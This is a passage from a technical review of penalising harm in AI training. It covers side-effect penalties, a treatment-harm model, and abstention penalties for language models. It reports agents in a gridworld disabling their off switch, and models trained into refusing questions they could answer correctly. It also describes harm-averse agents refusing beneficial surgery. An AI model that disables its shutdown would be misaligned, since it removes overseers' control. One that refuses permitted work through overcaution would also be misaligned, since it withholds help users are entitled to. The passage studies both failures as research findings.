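In the top row, the default action is no treatment, so an agent that only minimises harm can do so by never treating anyone. Beckers and colleagues call this choice of default highly problematic. Richens and colleagues instead subtract weighted harm from expected utility, and treatment 2 still beats no treatment until λ reaches 3. The objection therefore applies to heavy weights rather than to the definition of harm itself. There is a similar dispute in precision medicine. Mueller and Pearl suggest giving the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit, while Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0.

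The second column is also odd, because it counts treatment 1 as harming patients on whom the drug had no effect, on the grounds that a better drug was available for them. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable for all but simple causal models. For instance, it can't handle their dose model, where doses and outcomes vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues accept that the worst case is intractable but expect real applications to involve few variables.

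The designer also has to choose the default level, and that choice can reverse a decision. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a wellbeing of 0.5, while surgery brings full health, worth 1, with a small probability p of death, worth 0. If the default level is 1, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p. An agent that minimised harm would then refuse surgery even if it killed only one patient in a million. Prospect theory depends on its reference point in the same way, and here too a designer can make an agent timid by changing the default level without changing any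 weight.

### Estimating harm from records

A designer who wants to train an agent this way needs an estimate of how often each action does harm. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a method for sequences of decisions. At each step the agent's reward is

outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the probability that a person in this state does worse under the chosen action than they would have under a reference action. The weight β has the same role as λ above. The harm rate measures how many people do worse but not by how much, so a slight disappointment and a serious injury count equally. Li and colleagues also define a version that measures the size of the loss.

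The records show each patient's outcome under one action only. To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues first learn the average and the spread of outcomes for each action in each state. They then assume a correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this gives

harm rate = Φ(−(average gain) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads under each action, σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

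ρ cannot be estimated from such data, however much is collected. Suppose a treatment improves the average outcome by 1 and both spreads are 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ. They also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result.

After adjusting the rewards, they trained the agent with an ordinary algorithm. In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 steps, the harm-averse policy did the least harm of the four policies they compared. They then used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly records and four possible drug combinations. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.

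| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

At β = 5 the harm rate was 70% lower than without a penalty, but the outcome was 16% lower, a much larger loss than in the aripiprazole example. Most of that loss had already occurred at β = 3, and raising β from 5 to 7 lowered the outcome very little. The harm rate at β = 5 was also about 0.11 with ρ set to 0.5 or 1, so the improvement held when the assumption about ρ changed. But the harm rates in the table are estimates from the fitted model, so we can't use them to confirm that the model identifies the right patients.

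### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods need a utility for the outcome in question. A designer who never thought about the vase has none to give. Side-effect penalties are meant for this situation. They penalise any large change to the environment, so the designer doesn't have to name every object that could break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

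task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

The penalty should be large enough to send the robot around the vase but small enough to let a cooking robot break eggs for an omelette. The robot's behaviour also depends heavily on the baseline state, and Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show what each baseline encourages.

The obvious baseline is the world's starting state. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Agents penalised relative to this baseline took the dish off the belt, because otherwise the customer would eat the sushi and the world could not return to its starting state.

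A second option for the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that state the customer has eaten, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another environment, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents therefore collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

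The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Alexander Turner and colleagues used this baseline in attainable utility preservation, described below. The baseline needs a correction for delayed effects, because a vase placed on the belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen from both states if the agent did nothing from then on.

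The designer must also decide how to measure deviation from the baseline. A simple measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, so it gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach. A house with three vases has eight combinations of broken and whole, all reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes four of the eight unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, although the third vase adds only a quarter as much as the first.

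Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the penalty as the sum of how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with a baseline action such as doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A weight λ, divided by a scaling term, sets how much the total counts against the task reward.

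Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure with 20 random seeds each, using the best β for each combination. They scored desired behaviour as 1 and undesired behaviour as 0. In two worlds, a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0. With the stepwise inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in all three main worlds. The researchers picked β using the hidden score, so a designer without that score would probably get somewhat worse results.

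A fourth world had an off switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled it, because staying on increases what an agent can do and a penalty for losses ignores increases. Agents penalised for any change left the switch alone, but that penalty can also discourage useful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty for losses only, on the grounds that only negative effects deserve punishment.

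Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it is itself dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver lets go of the wheel, so an agent whose effects are compared with that crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but designers have to work out such a baseline separately for each task. These measures can also miss harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, so an action that harms a bystander but leaves the agent as capable as before may go unpenalised.

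### Larger worlds and larger penalties

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) moved the problem to a test environment with larger and less predictable worlds. The environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Nearby green patterns are worth no points, and a careless agent easily destroys them.

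Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The penalty did not depend on colour, so it gave the agents no information about which cells the test would check. They varied the penalty's size, which they also call λ, and tested each agent on 100 levels, ten times each. The table covers the levels where nothing changes unless the agent acts. Task scores and damage to green patterns are fractions of their maximum possible values.

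| Penalty per cell | Building: task score | Building: damage | Removing: task score | Removing: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

A penalty of 1 cut the damage by 40% in building and 30% in removing, and lowered task scores by about a tenth. Higher penalties made the agents increasingly inactive. At 2, building episodes lasted 978 steps on average, close to the limit of 1,000, so most agents never finished. Only a narrow range of penalties reduced damage without making the agents inactive, and even the best of these left much of the damage in place.

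Results were much worse in levels with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed new cells to return the grid to its starting state. With a penalty of 1.5, the task score was 0.01. In a separate task, the agent only had to reach an exit among moving patterns. It succeeded in 64% of runs with no penalty, 6.7% with a penalty of 0.1 and 3.4% with 0.2, and the damage didn't fall.

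The penalty's size alone can't explain the collapse in these changing worlds, since it happened at 0.1, a tenth of the penalty that worked well on still levels. The starting-state baseline penalises agents for changes they didn't cause, and Wainwright and Eckersley note that these penalties begin soon after each level starts, which discourages agents from moving on to a new one. Their sweep therefore gives more evidence about a crude baseline than about side-effect penalties in general.

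Later work in the same environment did better. In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported that attainable utility preservation with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal let SafeLife agents complete their tasks and avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. Outside side-effects research, *RLVP* (2026) reported that task success fell to zero with every random seed when a penalty was the only training signal. Agents reached high success with almost no violations when training also rewarded finishing the task, gave credit for the correct alternative to each penalised action, and began with examples of compliant behaviour.

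## How heavy penalties affect learning

The formulas for the best policy assume that the agent knows how likely each harm is. An agent in training has to learn these probabilities, and the penalty affects how well it learns them.

### Choosing and learning

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) distinguish making good use of what one knows from learning what one needs to know. They study classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category, and their main example looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm is an inconvenience, so suppose doctors consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers often build such a ratio into training by multiplying the loss, the number that training minimizes, by 99 for every image that shows pneumonia.

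The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. If an image leaves a chance q of pneumonia, the prediction with the lowest weighted loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The prediction is 50% when the real chance, q, is 1%, 92% when q is 10% and 99.9% when q is 90%. With this weight, a doctor who treats everyone with a prediction above 50% treats everyone whose real chance is above 1%, which is the right choice given the 99-to-1 ratio.

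A heavy penalty can also weaken the training signal. Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, and the classifier could learn to sort them into a group with a 10% chance of having it and a group with a 90% chance. Sorting them would cut the average loss by 53% without the weight, but by only 31% with it. The weighted classifier starts by predicting 99% for everyone, and after sorting it predicts 92% for one group and 99.9% for the other, so what it learned hardly changes its output. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is flatter here. Increasing all the weights together doesn't help, because engineers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

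The alternative is to train without the weight and apply the formula to the predictions afterwards. Autor and colleagues compared the two methods using a deep neural network on chest X-rays and a vision transformer on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In each test they gave one category 99 times the weight of any other and trained five times with each method. They scaled the weights so that both methods had the same expected loss before training. The table shows the average weighted loss on test images (lower is better) and a weighted score for correct classifications (higher is better).

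| Category with the heavy weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weighted afterwards | Score, weighted training | Score, weighted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
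| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighted training did worse than the other method on the loss it minimises. In every row except infiltration, its best run had a higher loss than the other method's worst run. The effect on classifications was smaller, and there was none for two of the diseases.

The weakened slope probably isn't the whole explanation, because weighting can also strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if 1% of patients have pneumonia and the classifier could sort patients into groups with chances of 0.1% and 10%, sorting them would reduce the loss by 34% without the weight and 57% with it. Pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of their training images. Infiltration, the most common of the four diseases at 10.5%, gained least from the unweighted method. Noise may also contribute, since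 a few heavily weighted images can dominate a training step.

The result only partly applies to agents. A classifier receives the correct label for every training image, whatever it predicts, and it outputs probabilities that a developer can reweight later. A policy outputs actions, and no formula converts the best action under one penalty into the best action under another. To use the unweighted method, the delivery robot would have to learn separately how often each route breaks the vase, then compare the routes using the designer's penalty.

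An agent's choices also determine what experience it gathers. A car that stays parked to avoid the collision penalty gets no experience of driving, and the X-ray experiments have no equivalent of this. But they do undermine the common assumption that training on the designer's true trade-off must give the best results as measured by that trade-off.

### Points off for wrong answers

Question answering by language models gives a cleaner test of penalty size, because each episode is a single choice with three possible outcomes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that most training and testing awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than abstaining. They proposed subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. For example, a user who wants answers only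 when the model is at least 90% sure would set the penalty for an error at 9 points.

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ and abstaining earns 0, then under the tolerated-risk formula the model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether telling models the penalty for errors is enough to make them more cautious. They gave 11 frontier models questions from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, allowed them to abstain, and told them that an error would cost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, while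 one that always abstains scores 0. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better, and some became less accurate as the penalty rose.

An overconfident model would behave the same way, since its estimated chance of error would be too low to justify abstaining. But Mohamadi and colleagues note that some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then answered anyway, which suggests a tendency learned in training. The models they name are from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

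The researchers next tested the penalty in training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the penalty could affect learning.

With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of λ = 1, 2 and 5 reduced errors to below 2%. These models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart. At λ = 10, errors fell below 1%, but after 80 training steps the model was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles, and that rate didn't fall to 10% until step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

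With a penalty of 20 per error, the λ = 20 model scored about 0 because it never answered. The λ = 10 model scored 0.559 per puzzle under the same scoring. As in the X-ray tests, training with the penalty used for scoring gave a worse result than training with a milder one.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
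|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 93% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Setting λ to 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points, but it also lowered the share of right answers by about 25 points. If an error really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, the increase is still worthwhile, because avoiding 3.5 points of errors is then worth 35 points of right answers. The increase is a poor choice if the designer picked 10 only to be on the safe side.

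Passing the questions that a cautious model declines to less heavily penalised models can recover some of the lost answers. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 10 model first, then the λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 models in turn until one answered. On MATH, this chain averaged 1.58 queries per problem and got 90% right, close to the 91% that the unpenalised model got by majority vote over 16 answers. However, the chain's error rate rose back to 10%. Without the unpenalised model at the end, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, much like the λ = 1 model alone.

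### A mild penalty in practice

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B using standard GRPO with a penalty of 1. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and each was supplied with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version that treated abstention the same as an error got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, so distinguishing the two halved the wrong answers and lowered right answers by less than 4 points.

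They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This changes the penalty ratio when gains and losses are measured relative to abstaining. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, a right answer gains 0.5 and a wrong one loses 1.5, so the ratio is 3.

| Reward for abstaining | Penalty ratio | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
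| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best because it has the highest "truthfulness", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so it favours the model trained with a ratio of 1. If each error counts three times, the last row scores 3.1 and the middle row −1.6.

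The same reward can work much worse in other settings. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, without retrieved documents, on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Errors fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, but the model abstained on 53.6% of questions, and correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83% of questions after training, and its correct answers fell from 23% to 11.9%.

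### How training pushes a model into silence

Gao and colleagues trace this excess caution to how GRPO compares each answer with its group's average. An abstention tends to score below average if the group contains a right answer, but always scores above average if the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, when the model gets many questions wrong, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions outnumber the other groups from which the model could learn about abstaining.

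When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, it has only two different rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Abstention is reinforced equally whether λ is 1 or 100. This is correct for that question, since every attempt to answer it failed, but it also makes the model more likely to abstain on other questions, including some it could have learned to answer. Once a group contains only abstentions, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from it. In tests with 64 questions per training batch, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. With larger batches, its accuracy still dropped early on.

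Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can drift into answering nothing even when training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and λ is 4.5. Answering gains an average of 0.45 per question in the first half and loses 3.4 in the second. The best policy answers only the first half and scores 0.225 per question overall, while answering everything scores −1.475.

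If training could separately adjust the model's tendency to answer each question, it would come close to the best policy. But a neural network shares most of its parameters between questions. If a shared quantity raises or lowers the tendency to answer every question, the second half of the questions pushes it down more than seven times as hard as the first half pushes it up. The model then starts to abstain on questions it can answer.

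Developers usually expect an anchor to prevent such a drift. The anchor is an extra term in training that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P be the probability that the model answers. The push from the reward and the pull of the anchor both contain the same factor:

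P(1 − P)

The factor is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. As the model stops answering, the anchor's pull weakens along with the push it was meant to resist. The model can still recover in principle, but recovery may take an extremely long time.

A developer who watches only the average reward will see steady improvement and miss the problem. In the example, the average reward rises from −1.475 to 0 as the model goes from answering everything to answering nothing. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time.

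Their proof requires that answering every question loses points on average, that questions share a bounded internal signal, and that abstaining is one of the actions the model can choose. If any of these conditions fails, the collapse does not occur in the class of models they analyse.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of trivia questions built so that answering all of them would lose points. The model's first output had to be one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. The researchers then tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model answers accurately. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer, so it had learned to refuse questions it could usually answer correctly.

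A control experiment removed the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. The model gave no answers for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most questions. The mixture of questions and the forced first token make these tests somewhat artificial, and Che and colleagues didn't test refusals in free text.

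Whether answering every question loses points also helps explain why the other experiments had different results. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama model got more questions right than wrong when it had retrieved documents, so answering everything gained points at λ = 1. Gao and colleagues' model got more questions wrong than right. In the logic puzzles, the unpenalised model ended training at about 84% right, just above the threshold for λ = 5 and below those for 10 and 20. The λ = 10 model almost stopped answering easy puzzles before recovering, and the λ = 20 model never recovered. These comparisons are rough because accuracy changes during training, but they suggest an easy check developers can do before training, which is to score the model under the planned penalty with abstention disabled. A negative score is a sign to expect trouble. Che and colleagues count at least 33 of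 more than 36 public frontier models that score below zero on a 2025 knowledge test that uses λ = 1.

Once answers become rare, dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the extra weight on wrong answers. With groups of eight, a lone answer among seven abstentions gets a score of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of λ, so the effective penalty is 1. A designer who set λ to 4.5 wanted answers only above 82% confidence, but training now encourages them above 50%. A heavy penalty can therefore make the model abstain on most questions and still encourage guesses on the rest. Discarding groups in which all samples score the same, a common way to save effort, doesn't prevent the collapse.

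### Rewards that depend on the group

Gao and colleagues' fix bases the reward on the group of answers sampled for each question. If at least one answer is right, the question counts as solvable, and both wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that groups without a right answer provide no learning signal and can't push the model towards abstaining. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions.

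The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, which it was trained on, and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions it was not trained on.

| Training | NaturalQuestions: right | Wrong | Abstained | BioASQ: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
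| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward depends on group | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

Compared with the fixed penalty, the new reward raised correct answers by about 8 points on NaturalQuestions and 19 on BioASQ, but it also raised errors by about 5 points on each. It still produced far fewer correct answers than training without any credit for abstaining.

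This method also prevents the designer from setting the penalty ratio. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 83% of the time. When they do, the method classes the question as solvable and penalises abstention, even though the model gets it wrong four times in five. That may suit a quiz, but a designer who considers a wrong answer ten times as bad as a right answer is good cannot build that ratio into the reward.

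### Training the confidence and applying the penalty later

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier rule, which gives the best average score when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. The penalty enters only after training, when the developer shows an answer if c is above λ/(1 + λ) and otherwise shows "I don't know". This is the remedy from the X-ray study applied to language models: learn the probabilities first and weight the errors afterwards. The developer can also change λ without retraining.

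The weight α has to be above 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and correctly reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average. If it always answered wrongly and reported 0, it would score 1, so training would reward it for getting worse. With α = 2, the scores are 1.39 and 1, so training rewards the more accurate behavior.

Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mixture of questions. The share of questions it answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% with 94% accuracy. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

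### One model for many penalties

A developer may want a single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the user states, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by drawing λ at random for each training question and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. They suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model's behavior barely changed with the stated target.

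*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces Wu and colleagues' failure to their training method, GRPO. The user states a target p, the minimum accuracy wanted among the answers given, and the penalty for an error is p/(1 − p). Most of GRPO's groups of sampled answers contained only one or two distinct rewards. When there are two, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty, so the model received almost the same training signal at every target.

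Once He and colleagues removed the division, questions with high targets dominated training and made it unstable, because the penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. They solved this by multiplying all the rewards for a given target p by (1 − p)^b. At b = 1, with a target of 90%, a right answer gets 0.1 and a wrong answer gets −0.9. The penalty is still 9 times the reward. Changing b doesn't affect this ratio, so the best policy stays the same.

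What the model learned still depended on b. When b was fixed at 0, the model soon distinguished between targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply. Fixing b at 1 made training more stable, but the model hardly distinguished between targets. He and colleagues therefore raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that large penalties early on taught the model to abstain and smaller ones later kept training stable.

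As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was about 9 points short of the highest target. When forced to answer every question, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained only for right answers (57.4% against 58.2%).

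A 30-billion-parameter version came closer, falling short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points over all the test questions pooled, but on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it fell short by about 37 points. Stating a target of 90% therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reach it on unfamiliar material.

He and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains a model to report its confidence and applies the threshold afterwards. On a measure that counts both errors and missed right answers, the reporting method scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and theirs scored higher with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236), so neither is clearly ahead. Putting the penalty into training can work, but matching the results of a threshold applied afterwards required changes to the reward scale and the training algorithm.

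### Dangers the agent stops meeting

Wrong answers are frequent enough for a model to learn from them, but rare disasters are harder to learn from because the agent may hardly ever experience the penalty. Suppose success brings a reward of 1, a harm carries a penalty of 999,999, and the risk of harm is one in a million, so the expected reward for acting is about 0. In 100,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that no harm occurs and the agent's average reward is 1. If one harm occurs, the average is about −9. An agent that learns from such averages will probably be either too bold or too timid, and a larger penalty widens the gap between the two averages.

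An agent can also forget a danger after learning to avoid it. Many agents learn from a memory of recent steps. If an agent drives off a cliff once every 10,000 steps, a memory of 100,000 steps holds about ten falls. Once the agent improves and falls only once in a million steps, the memory usually holds none. As training adjusts the network to other situations, its estimate of what happens near the cliff then drifts until the agent tries the edge again. Raising the penalty doesn't help while the memory contains no falls to apply it to.

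Zachary Lipton and colleagues described this cycle in 2016, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They added a second network, the fear model, which learns to predict whether a catastrophe is likely within the next few steps. It trains on a separate store of states that came shortly before past catastrophes, so these examples remain available after the agent has stopped producing new ones. The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted danger, so it is penalised for approaching a catastrophe and doesn't need to repeat one to keep avoiding it. In their experiments, this solved simple problems on which a standard agent kept repeating catastrophes, and it improved scores in several Atari games. The fear model still needs some catastrophes to learn from, and these are safer to produce in a simulator than on a real road.

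The later work on language models also found that the effect of a reward depends on what the learner still tries. When Gao and colleagues used the plain right-or-wrong reward for all questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage offered +1 for abstaining on questions that the model couldn't solve, but the model never abstained, so it never earned that reward. It finished with 44.5% of its answers wrong and an abstention rate of zero.

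## Agents penalised for unethical acts in games and social dilemmas

A program can check a model's answer to a maths problem and subtract a penalty if it is wrong. Lying and stealing are harder to detect. To penalise them, a designer can have people label the possible acts in advance, or use a classifier trained on human moral judgments to score each act as it comes up. In a simple enough game, the designer can write a rule instead, such as "do not defect against a player who has just cooperated".

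### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 text adventures made by Infocom in the 1980s into a test of moral behaviour. In these games, the player types commands and the program describes what happens. A group of students learned the language the games are written in and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking each line where something morally relevant happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. An act with a bad side is labelled bad even if something else might justify it.

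The games' own scores often reward bad behaviour. Along routes written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The researchers trained an agent that used GPT-2, an early language model, to propose commands. The agent learned an action value for each command, an estimate of the total reward that would follow. The researchers kept the games' labels for grading and based the penalty on a separate classifier trained on everyday moral judgments. If the classifier's score for an action passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from that action's value when choosing, which effectively banned it. In another version, the agent lost 0.5 reward after each immoral act. The researchers also ran both versions with the games' labels in place of the classifier.

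| Penalty | Who judges the act | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| 10 off the action value | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| 10 off the action value | Labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The immorality score adds up the seriousness of all harmful acts towards others. With the classifier, the ban reduced the score by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text gives 64%, which is roughly how much higher 3.13 is than 1.90. With the labels, the ban reduced the score by 96% and lowered completion by about 4%.

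The table seems to favour penalties on the action value over penalties in the reward, but the two also differ in size, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't vary the size of either. A larger deduction from the reward might have worked as well by the end of training. The ban has one advantage that doesn't depend on size, because an agent penalised through its reward has to commit an act before it can learn from the penalty. The agent with the ban behaved better at every stage of training. But a penalty in the reward can reflect an act's consequences, which the wording of a command may not reveal.

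They also tried subtracting 10 times the classifier's probability of immorality, without a threshold. A harmless command with a score of 0.2 then loses 2 points, so the classifier's small errors affect nearly every choice. Immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%, both worse than with the threshold.

The small loss of performance is weaker evidence than it looks, because these agents completed less than 4% of the games. An agent with random action values completed 0.88%. The expert routes include few unnecessary immoral actions but still reach an immorality score of 14.12 by the end of the games. Finishing therefore seems to require a good deal of harm, and the trained agents rarely got far enough to have to choose between finishing and avoiding harm.

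### MACHIAVELLI

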